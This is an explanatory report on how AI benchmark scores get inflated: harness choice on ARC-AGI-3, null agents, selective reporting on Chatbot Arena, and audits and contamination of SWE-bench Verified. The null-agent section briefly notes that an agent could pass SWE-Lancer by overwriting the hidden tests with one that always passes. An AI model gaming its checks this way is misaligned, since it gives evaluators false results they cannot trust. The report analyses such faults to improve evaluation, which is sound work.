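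BP35 may simply be harder than TR87. In the foundation's human tests, 6 of 12 people finished TR87 and 2 of 14 finished BP35, the lowest rate for any of the 25 public games.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a further result from the Duke team, whose agent scored 50.2% on the whole public set. Even with full marks on the three games the researchers had worked on, the agent would have averaged about 43% on the other 22. The score is self-reported, and the entry is dated March 2026, when the foundation was only just releasing the full set. If the other games were still new to the researchers, a good part of the scaffold's benefit carried over to those games. The scaffold was also fairly general, because it let the model run code to search its own history of moves.

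Success on 22 more games of the same kind does not show that the scaffold helps with anything else, so the objection about domain-specific overfitting still applies. The foundation did not test the scaffolds outside ARC-AGI-3.

### What the official scaffold threw away

The official tests did use a scaffold in the ordinary sense, since a program had to decide what the model saw on each turn. OpenAI examined that program after its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the benchmark. It reported on 29 July 2026 that the program deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.

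The program also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold about 42 screens at most. One level of VC33 takes around 50 moves, so the program could drop the level's first screens before the model finished it.

OpenAI replaced this program with one that kept the private reasoning and used compaction, which summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about one sixth as much text. OpenAI did not give separate figures for the two changes.

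OpenAI ran this test itself, on games that the foundation does not accept as a measure of progress, which is a reason to be careful with the 38.3% as an absolute score. The comparison is less affected, because the same model played the same games both times and neither setting contains information about the games. Both settings were also already part of the service OpenAI sold to developers, which is how good ideas were expected to reach the official leaderboard, according to the March paper.

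### GPT-6 Astra under both conditions

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, the foundation tested it on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers. The table rounds the costs to the nearest $100.

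| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

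The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter harness and reasoning switched off than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it also used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) with the Provider Adapter harness.

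With the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning effort. The foundation does not explain this. Without private reasoning, a model may do its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness keeps. At low effort, some of that thinking may move into private reasoning, which the harness discards. If so, the result supports OpenAI's complaint. The difference could also be partly chance, since the foundation bases each score on a single run.

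The foundation also watched Astra play with PRO-LONG, a scaffold that lets the model write and run code. Astra wrote small tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program to predict the movements of patrols. The foundation regards such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and points out that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. It decided to report labeled Standard and Provider Adapter results side by side on its leaderboard from then on.

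### A common interface or the conditions of use

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a fair basis for comparison. If each company uses its own memory features, a gap between two models may come from those features instead of the models. A common interface removes that difference, but it does not affect all models equally. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning as they work, and the Standard harness discards it. A model that writes more of its thinking in its visible replies would lose less. The Standard score therefore depends partly on how well a model works with an unfamiliar memory setup, and a lead of a few points may reflect that instead of skill at learning games.

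The comparison with people favours the Provider Adapter harness. The foundation says in its *Official Testing Policy* that it tries to give every test-taker, human or AI, the same procedure. Its human testers could not take notes, but they could remember what they were trying to do from one move to the next. A model that loses its reasoning after each move has a handicap that they did not. The foundation replies that a future AGI should be able to solve the games even under the Standard conditions. This may be true, but a model that is good at learning unfamiliar games can still fail under those conditions because it takes poor notes.

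OpenAI argues that a test should match the way people use a model. Retained reasoning and compaction do well by the standards SPEC and TPC applied to optimisations, because they help with many kinds of long task, any developer can buy them, and they contain no strategies for the games. TNW objects that the 99.9% belongs to "an assembled system", while the product on sale is a model. But developers can buy the memory features through the same service as the model, so the distinction matters little here.

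The Provider Adapter harness is less suitable for ranking companies. Each company designs its own features, and the foundation cannot read the reasoning that OpenAI's system keeps between moves, so a company could gradually tune its features to the games without outsiders noticing. As a partial safeguard, the foundation tests commercial services only if they earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with many customers has to build generally useful things. This safeguard is weak. Intel also had many customers when it shipped a compiler with a special optimisation for one SPEC program.

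When a benchmark publishes two scores, people can mistakenly compare one model's score from the first column with another's from the second. TNW found that reports of Astra's launch widely compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and admitted that its own coverage had done the same. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7%. The nearest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and compaction is OpenAI's 38.3%, on the public games.

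Reporting both conditions is still better than choosing one. It resembles SPEC's base and peak scores, and is a milder step than TPC's division of TPC-D into two benchmarks. Chollet and colleagues report that the foundation did something similar in late 2025, when it created a leaderboard category for scaffolds after a company called Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%. Poetiq's scaffold had the model repeatedly check and improve its answers, which increased the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. Astra's memory features made its runs cheaper, which suggests that they mostly removed a handicap. The Provider Adapter result is the better evidence of whether an AI system can learn an unfamiliar game efficiently.

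### Saturated with one scaffold and not with another

With the Standard harness, ARC-AGI-3 still separates the best models. Astra scored 62.7% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, both well below the maximum. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra's best score was within 0.1 points of the maximum, and all six of its scores were within 3.2 points of one another, too close for single runs to show which setting is best. The benchmark is saturated for Astra with this harness, though it could still distinguish between weaker models.

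A rule to retire ARC-AGI-3 once a model reached 95% would have been ambiguous in September 2026 unless it also named the scaffold. The foundation has kept the benchmark in use. It says that Astra "clears this bar" but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It calls ARC-AGI-3 a useful playground for studying how agents explore, and has begun looking for harder questions for its next benchmarks.

Scaffold developers have reported many other high scores. On the community leaderboard, the agent Tycho has 100% on the public games, Retrodict has 99.9% and baseline1 has 99.0%. The foundation's own adaptation of OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, scored only 5.2% despite having access to memory and code. But it was tested two months before the three high scores, and the leaderboard does not show which models the agents used, so the scaffolds may not explain the whole difference.

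Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with Strands' open-source toolkit for building agents, against 30.16% on the official leaderboard. Strands does not sell a particular model. The article does not name the set of games, but it says the agent wrote 734 scripts "across 25 games". The public set has 25 games, while each private set has 55. Strands was therefore almost certainly comparing a score on public games with one on semi-private games, and attributing the whole difference to its scaffold.

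Strands also describes its scaffold as the same minimal one that developers use every day. Yet the published code follows PRO-LONG, which other researchers had already used to play ARC-AGI-3. The result may still be genuine, and anyone can check it because the code is public. If so, it would show that Opus 5 can finish the public games with the help of code and a scaffold that suits them. TNW reports that Nvidia also built a scaffold with which Opus 5 cleared every level. Neither result shows what Opus 5 would score on the semi-private games with the memory features Astra had.

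### Private games, new versions and tolerances

The foundation has several defences against inflated scores besides its choice of scaffold. Companies must agree not to retain data from the semi-private games. Because some leakage is still possible, the foundation plans to release a new version of ARC-AGI about once a year to shift attention to fresh tasks. It has also made most of the games private. ARC-AGI-3 has 110 private games and 25 public ones, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for every private one. The foundation gave the private games different mechanics from the public ones, which makes it harder to prepare for them by training on imitations of the public set.

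ARC Prize has been less consistent about spending limits. It states that no semi-private run may cost more than $10,000, and it says in the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* that the leaderboard shows only systems below that amount. All twelve of Astra's runs exceeded the limit, the cheapest by over $7,000. To enforce it, the foundation would have had to stop every run early or leave the model out.

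Under the policy, when outsiders submit an open-source system for verification, the foundation runs it on the semi-private tasks and accepts the score if it is within a set margin of the score on the public tasks. The margin is 10 percentage points for ARC-AGI-1, 3 for ARC-AGI-2 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3. It varies because the public and private tasks are not equally difficult in each version.

The foundation has contradicted itself about the relative difficulty of ARC-AGI-3's public games. Its paper, as revised in April 2026, describes them as "materially easier than the private set", while its current policy describes them as harder and says that systems should therefore score higher on the semi-private games. Neither document explains the discrepancy. According to ARC Prize, the foundation issued new versions of at least 15 public games when it changed the scoring, but the April revision already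 includes the new scoring and still describes the public games as easier. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the official leaderboard, which is consistent with the paper, though one model's scores cannot settle the question.

The disagreement affects how to interpret the check. Suppose a system scores 90% on the public games and 78% on the semi-private ones. If the public games are easier, one would expect a gap of about that size. If they are harder, the system should have scored higher on the semi-private games, and its lower score suggests that someone tuned it to the public ones. The result passes in both cases because the rule depends only on the size of the gap.

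The foundation also treats a narrowing gap between public and semi-private scores as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked. That works for ARC-AGI-1, where public scores are normally higher and a leak would raise semi-private scores towards them. If the policy is right that semi-private scores are normally higher on ARC-AGI-3, a leak there would widen the gap.

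## Measuring how much of a score gain is inflation

Maintainers can estimate how much of a gain is inflated by comparing public and semi-private scores, as ARC Prize does, or by several other methods. It makes sense to start with the methods that take the least work, because a fault in the test can make the more laborious ones pointless.

### Agents that do nothing

A null agent is a program that makes no real attempt at a benchmark's tasks. It may return an empty reply, guess at random or print everything it can find. It costs almost nothing to run, and its score shows how many points a system could earn without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

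In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran tau-bench, a customer service simulation, with an agent that returned empty replies. Some of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, but the grader checks only that the booking records are unchanged. The empty-reply agent therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. Only 6% of the retail tasks had this fault. On a few other tasks, the grader looked for a piece of text from the database, so an agent could pass by printing the whole database.

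Zhu and colleagues created the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. In seven, passing a task did not reliably require the ability the benchmark was supposed to test. Seven had graders that could misjudge the result, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported scores.

Testing with a program that does nothing will miss some of these faults. In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could overwrite the hidden tests with one that always passed and score 100%. CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites, gave credit for one kind of attack whenever the command SLEEP appeared in the database log, even if the command never ran. Maintainers therefore need several null agents, including some that imitate a solution without solving the task.

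Maintainers should report a real agent's results separately for the tasks the null agent passes and the tasks the null agent fails. Subtracting the null agent's score from the real agent's can be badly wrong, because it ignores which tasks the real agent passed. Suppose the null agent passes 38 tasks on a 100-task test and a real agent passes 60. If the real agent passed all 38 of the tasks the null agent passed, it solved only 22 of the other 62, or 35%. If it passed none of those 38, it solved 60 of the other 62, or 97%. A gain that comes mostly from tasks the null agent passes is suspicious, because the new system may just give up more often. It may also have become better at recognising impossible requests, so someone has to read its replies to find out.

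Null agents can't detect tasks that no one can pass. In OSWorld, which tests computer use, changes to websites since the benchmark's release had broken 13 of the 46 tasks for the Chrome browser. Zhu and colleagues estimated that this lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 points. If the maintainers repaired such tasks between two releases, a system tested on the later release could score higher than one tested on the earlier release without being any better. The checklist recommends an automatic solver that completes each task correctly, to show that the task can be done.

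### New tasks from the original recipe

Once the test passes these checks, researchers can collect new tasks by the original method and run the same systems on them. The method must be well documented, and people must be willing to follow it. A lower score on the new tasks may mean that the old score was inflated.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports such an experiment with ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled pictures for testing image recognition. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on the new ImageNet pictures and by 3% to 15% on the new CIFAR-10 pictures, though the new pictures may just have been harder. Later classifiers lost less than earlier ones, even though their designers had had more opportunity to fit them to the old test. Each point of improvement on the original pictures brought more than one point on the new ones. So the gains carried over,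 although the old scores were a poor guide to the level of accuracy on new pictures.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), a later replication, did find signs of contamination. It tested models on GSM1k, a new set of problems in the style of GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and several model families did worse at almost every size. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K problems also tended to have larger drops, which suggests exposure during training. The leading models showed little or no overfitting, but developers have replaced them several times since 2024, so this is weak evidence about current models.

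Researchers can partly correct for difficulty by running an older system on the new problems too. In the invented coding test, one system fixed 40% of the bugs and its successor fixed 50%. Suppose that on 200 new bugs, the older system fixes 34% and the successor fixes 42%. The gain is eight points on the new bugs, compared with ten on the old ones, so most of it has survived, even if both original scores were too high. Without the older system's result, the successor's drop from 50% to 42% would look like eight points of inflation.

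Recent tests use other methods to keep their questions fresh. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compares coding scaffolds on private tasks designed to avoid contamination, but this can't show how inflated the same systems' published scores are. Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where members of the public vote on which of two anonymous models answered their question better, gets new questions every day, but some are repeats. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that 7.3% of a sample of prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% including near-copies.

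### Crossing models with scaffolds

A new release often changes both the model and the scaffold. To separate their effects, testers can run each model with each scaffold on the same tasks. Suppose the invented coding test gives these results:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 46% |
| New model | 43% | 50% |

The developer announces a rise from 40% to 50%. The new model raises the score by three points when run with the old scaffold, and the new scaffold raises it by six when run with the old model. The remaining point is an interaction, since the new scaffold works slightly better with the new model than with the old one. Most of the gain therefore came from the scaffold.

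For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. They did not test every model with several scaffolds on every benchmark. On three benchmarks, they planned to compare a specialised scaffold with a generalist one whose setup stayed the same throughout, but they dropped tau-bench because its official scaffold contained leaked examples. The specialised scaffold beat the generalist one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, and in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a smaller version of the programming test.

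If each comparison were a coin toss, a given side would win at least 9 of 12 about 7% of the time and at least 11 of 12 about 0.3% of the time, so the 11 of 12 result is much harder to explain by chance. But the specialised scaffold for CORE-Bench has prompts about reproducing research, which might help with any paper. Kapoor and colleagues did not test it on new papers, so its advantage could be inflation, useful specialisation or both.

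They also found that on Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI models with SeeAct. A leaderboard that used only one of these scaffolds would have favoured one company's models.

A score difference between scaffolds means little until testers know how much scores vary across identical runs. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examines public entries for SWE-bench Verified. When a model was entered with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between its best and worst scores was 15.6 points. The median gap was 5.4 points among entries that shared both model and scaffold, though one such pair differed by 23 points (116 of 500 tasks). Teams chose to submit these entries, so effort and tuning may account for some of the differences.

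Controlled studies have found smaller effects. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compares three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks. According to the summary in *Harness or Model?*, their success rates with the same model differed by at most 8 points, and only the largest difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. Tokens per solved task varied by up to a factor of 40, so the choice of scaffold might still matter a great deal to a buyer. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares changing the scaffold with repeating the same run. It finds that no scaffold leads consistently on hard tasks and that a scaffold that helps one model may hurt another.

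Much larger swings have appeared in small samples. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, GPT-4o scored 66.7% on tau-bench with one scaffold and 40% with another. Each score came from a single trial of 15 tasks, so the 26.7-point difference amounts to four tasks. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about plus or minus 34 points.

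*When Agents Fail* (2026) describes a more thorough design. It tests every pairing of four models and four scaffolds on four benchmarks, and three of those models with the same scaffolds on two others. Within each benchmark, every pairing gets the same tasks, tool permissions and resource limits, and attempts each task four times. The three models tested on all six benchmarks account for 72 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and 35,472 scheduled attempts. Few benchmark maintainers have the resources to do this for every release, but they could test two models with two scaffolds and repeat each task.

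Two scaffolds can produce the same average score while succeeding on different tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% on CORE-Bench with each of two scaffolds, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks, so each scaffold must have solved six that the other did not. Some of this difference could be chance. However, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which analyses several agent leaderboards, estimates an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varies more across scaffolds than across models. It recommends testing models with several scaffolds if the aim is to judge the models themselves.

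The evidence is mixed on whether model rankings stay the same when the scaffold changes. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* finds that on some benchmarks, changing the scaffold can substantially alter which models appear best. But *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations in which the ranking stayed stable, even though absolute scores became harder to predict. Both findings could be true if the top models change places but stay above the weaker ones.

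A poor adapter between the scaffold and the benchmark can also distort the comparison. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. A tester who saw only the first figure might conclude that another scaffold's much higher score was inflated.

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested a scaffold change that shortens old tool results as the model's memory fills up and steps in when the agent repeats itself or stalls. With a small memory limit, the number of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. The same change, without adjustment, also helped three other models, so the benefit was evidently not limited to one model. However, all four models attempted the same tasks, so a separate test is needed to show whether the gain carries over to other tasks.

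### The transfer ratio

Before tuning begins, the maintainers hide a set of similar tasks from the developers. They later run the system with and without the change on both the hidden tasks and the tasks used for tuning. The transfer ratio is the gain on the hidden tasks divided by the gain on the tasks used for tuning.

Suppose a new scaffold raises the score from 40% to 70% on the tuned-on tasks and from 40% to 48% on the unseen ones. Then

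transfer ratio = (48 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 8/30 ≈ 0.27

Eight of the 30 points carry over, and the other 22 are specific to the tasks in the test. A ratio near 1 means almost all the gain carries over. A negative ratio means the change made the system worse on unseen tasks, as sometimes happened with the optimiser GEPA on Terminal-Bench.

The ratio can look more precise than it is. If each of the four percentages comes from a different set of 200 tasks, the gain on unseen tasks is 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 18. Fieller's method, a standard calculation, gives an interval for the ratio from about −0.06 to 0.65. The result is therefore compatible with none of the scaffold's benefit carrying over to unseen tasks, or with well over half of it doing so.

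Testers can get a better estimate by running the same tasks before and after the change. Suppose the new scaffold solves 24 of the 200 unseen tasks that the old one failed, and fails 8 that the old one solved. On the tasks used for tuning, it solves 64 that the old one failed and fails 4 that the old one solved. The gains are still 8 and 30 points, but testers can now ignore the many tasks whose results didn't change in the calculation. The last line of the table assumes the same proportions with 1,000 tasks in each set.

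| Design | Gain on unseen tasks, 95% interval | Transfer ratio, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks per score, different tasks before and after | −2 to 18 points | −0.06 to 0.65 |
| 200 tasks per set, same tasks before and after | 3 to 13 points | 0.08 to 0.48 |
| 1,000 tasks per set, same tasks before and after | 6 to 10 points | 0.18 to 0.36 |

Even the middle design shows that the scaffold helps elsewhere and that more than half the gain is specific to the test. It would not justify a rule with a cutoff ratio of 0.25. The ratio is also unstable when the gain on the tuned-on tasks is small. If that gain is 3 points with an error of 5, the ratio is meaningless, and the maintainers should report both gains instead.

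Unequal difficulty between the benchmark and the unseen tasks also distorts the ratio, and adding more tasks won't fix that. A rise from 40% to 70% on the benchmark multiplies the odds of success by 3.5, from 2:3 to 7:3. If the unseen tasks are much easier and the starting score on them is 85%, multiplying the odds by 3.5 raises that score to about 95%. The gain is only about 10 points, so the ratio of the two gains is about 0.34, even though the change helped equally as measured by odds. Very hard unseen tasks can also lower the ratio, because so few are within reach. Differences in difficulty can also push the ratio above 1, which may be what happened with the new ImageNet pictures.

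The simplest precaution is to split one pool of tasks at random into seen and unseen sets before anyone starts tuning. If that is no longer possible, the maintainers can choose unseen tasks on which the original system scores about the same as on the seen ones. They also need to limit how often developers see results on the unseen tasks, or the developers will start tuning to those too.

### The best of many private attempts

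A score can be inflated even if nobody tunes anything. Suppose a developer enters 27 equally good models in a benchmark and publishes only the highest score. Each score equals the true value plus some random error, and the developer has picked the entry with the luckiest error. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve,

expected best score ≈ true value + 2.0 × standard error

where the standard error is the typical size of the random error in one score. The multiplier is about 0.85 for the best of 3 entries, 1.5 for the best of 10 and 2.25 for the best of 50. Most of the advantage therefore comes from the first few attempts.

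Singh and colleagues tracked anonymous models on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard from January to March 2025. They attributed 27 of them to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten to Google. The Arena let developers test such variants privately and did not require them to publish the scores. Most of the leading authors worked for Cohere, which also enters models on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge this in the paper.

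To show the role of luck, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who picks the best of many scores benefits from that noise. Each interval extends about 21 points either side of the score. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average.

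The paper's simulation is less convincing. It gives a benefit of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the result depends on how much the simulated models vary, and that the researchers chose this amount arbitrarily. Arena's own analysis found an effect of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Under the formula above, that would correspond to a standard error of about 5 points, roughly half that of the Cohere copies. Much of the disagreement about the size of the effect may therefore be due to how many votes each private model receives.

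Arena also argues that private testing benefits everyone by helping developers find their best models. This is partly true when the variants differ in quality. If their true scores vary as much as the random errors do, about half of the winner's expected advantage is real. The rest should disappear when new people vote on the winner, so a model whose score was inflated by selection should do worse in a fresh test than in the one that led the developer to publish it. Its score could also fall because the questions or the competing models changed, so it helps to retest some of the models that lost.

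Private entries also give developers more user prompts, an advantage that a fresh vote won't remove. Singh and colleagues report that entering three variants instead of one raised the share of prompts they collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. Developers can use these prompts to tune later models to the questions Arena users ask.

The Llama 4 episode also involved a separate problem, because the version of Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard was one that Meta had customised for human preference. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces a statement by the organisers that Meta should have made this clearer. The organisers then added the publicly released version for comparison. This problem differs from choosing the luckiest score, which exaggerates the ability of the chosen model, because a special version's score may not apply to the released model at all.

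Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each developer to a stated number of variants at once, such as three. Arena first responded that it published a score only for the model a developer released. Willison objected that this misses the main point, because developers can use the private scores to choose which model to release.

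Arena's current policy still lets developers test several private variants and shares the results only with them. If a company tests a model anonymously and later releases it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until it has collected "enough fresh votes" after the release. In its original reply, Arena promised a similar label only when a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, but it set the threshold at 2,000 fresh votes. The current rule covers more models but does not specify how many votes are needed.

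The policy also doesn't state whether the final score includes votes cast before release. If 1,000 pre-release votes gave a model 22 extra points and Arena pools them with 2,000 post-release votes, the model keeps about 7 of those points. Using only the post-release votes would remove the selection effect entirely, but the score would be based on fewer votes.

Other rules now make it harder to enter a special version. A developer that offers a model on Arena shortly before its public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Arena will remove the score if it finds that they differ. Arena's April 2026 policy let developers choose a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) for tests of public models, but the current policy no longer mentions this option.

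### Gains that carry over only to similar tests

Singh and colleagues also trained three versions of a small language model, taking 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples from Chatbot Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70% Arena data. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

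Singh and colleagues concluded that the gains were highly specific to the Arena. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes, so the result doesn't show what would happen on its leaderboard. MMLU is also a poor measure of transfer here, because a model can learn to give clearer and more helpful answers to open questions without learning more facts. The experiment shows that training on Arena data helps with other questions from Arena users but not with MMLU. It leaves open whether the training would help people who use the model at work.

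How much of a score gain is inflation depends on what the maintainers claim the benchmark represents. Suppose a scaffold gains 30 points on the bugs in a coding benchmark and 29 on thousands of new bugs from the same open-source Python projects, but only 3 on a bank's private Java code. The transfer ratio, which is the gain on the new tasks divided by the gain on the benchmark, is 0.97 for the Python bugs and 0.1 for the Java code. Almost none of the gain is inflation if the benchmark stands for bug fixing in those Python projects, but most of it may be if the benchmark stands for programming in general. More tasks or repeated runs can make both ratios more precise, but they can't determine which one matters.

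## Auditing the tasks and the grader: SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Fresh tasks and repeated runs are of little use if the grader rejects correct answers. Skilled people have to read the tasks and tests one by one to find such faults. OpenAI has organised three such reviews of the SWE-bench family of programming tests. The first, in 2024, produced SWE-bench Verified. The second led OpenAI to abandon that benchmark in February 2026, and the third led it to stop supporting the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, five months later.

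### How 1,699 problems became 500

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, built each task from a GitHub pull request in which a developer fixed a reported issue and added unit tests. The model starts from the code as it was before the fix, and the grader runs two groups of tests on its patch. Tests that fail on the old code and pass after the developer's fix check whether the patch solves the issue. Tests that pass both before and after the fix check whether the patch has broken anything else. The model is not given the tests, and its patch must pass all of them.

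Developers write such tests to check their own fix, and the tests may reject a different fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, in which a user reported that a function ignored one of its options. The developers decided to phase out the option and show a warning. The hidden test requires the exact wording of that warning, but the model sees only the user's report.

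OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 randomly chosen problems. Three developers rated each problem from 0 to 3 on two possible faults: a description too vague to work from, and tests that would reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded any problem that even one developer rated 2 or 3 on either fault. The developers flagged 38.3% of the problems for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. With other faults included, the screening removed 68.3%.

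About 540 problems passed the screening. OpenAI reduced these to 500 by keeping as many as it could of those that would take a developer more than an hour and choosing the rest at random. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set and 16% on the original. The new set contained a larger share of easy problems, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible ones.

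### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they flagged.

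| Fault | Share of the 138 | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they require details of the code that the description does not specify | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide: they check features that the description does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| All flawed tasks | 59.4% | 82 |

The tests for one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, are too narrow. They import `get_annotation`, a function the developer happened to write as part of the fix. If a patch solves the problem without a function of that name, the tests stop with an error before they check anything. The tests for a task from the mathematics library SymPy are too wide. They cover three issues that the developer fixed in one pull request, but the task description covers only one.

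The 82 flawed tasks are 59.4% of those OpenAI audited, but only 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI audited tasks that a capable model kept failing, because faults were most likely there. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* wrongly applied the 59.4% figure to the whole benchmark.

The 2024 screening had looked for the same faults but still missed at least one flawed task in six. This may be because a reader who has just seen the developer's fix can easily mistake it for the only reasonable one. When a strong model fails the same task repeatedly, reviewers have a reason to look again, so maintainers may need to repeat even a thorough audit as models improve.

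### Memory and the hidden requirements

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one task, from the web framework Django, the hidden tests use a parameter called `edit_only`, which is not clearly specified in the task description. In its private reasoning, GPT-5.2 described the parameter as "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django introduced it in version 4.1, and the model had evidently learned this from material published after the fix.

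Contamination and narrow tests make each other worse. When the tests require a name that the description omits, a model that remembers the name from the original fix has a large advantage over one that solves the problem independently. If the description were complete, both could pass. As models solve more of the sound tasks, these faulty ones may account for more of the difference between the leading models.

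OpenAI also built an automated probe to test three models for contamination. GPT-5 received each task's ID, description, original fix and tests, then questioned GPT-5.2 Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns. It could change its approach after each answer and supply the opening words of the other model's reply. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each answer contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer.

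The published examples are not equally convincing. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced both the old and the new version of the pattern Django uses to check usernames. GPT-5.2 received a hint about missing usernames and reproduced a fix that also covered missing passwords, which the hint had not mentioned. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy. But the fix had deleted those lines, so any agent attempting the task would be given them. Remembering them shows exposure to Astropy's source code but would be little help in the test.

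OpenAI reported that every model it tested could reproduce a fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. It concluded that gains on the benchmark "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed" to it in training. The test shows contamination in models from three companies, but OpenAI did not report how many tasks were affected, so the test cannot show how much of any score gain is inflation.

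### A ceiling near 84%

If nobody can fairly solve the 82 flawed tasks, the highest sound score is

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

The best score at the time, 80.9%, corresponds to about 404 tasks. If all of those were sound, only 14 of the 418 sound tasks remained unsolved, and the benchmark was close to saturation. But if the top model passed 31 flawed tasks, as GPT-5.2 did, it solved only 373 sound ones, or 89% of them, and 45 remained. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is only 30 tasks, so a few dozen tasks solved from memory could greatly change the apparent rate of progress.

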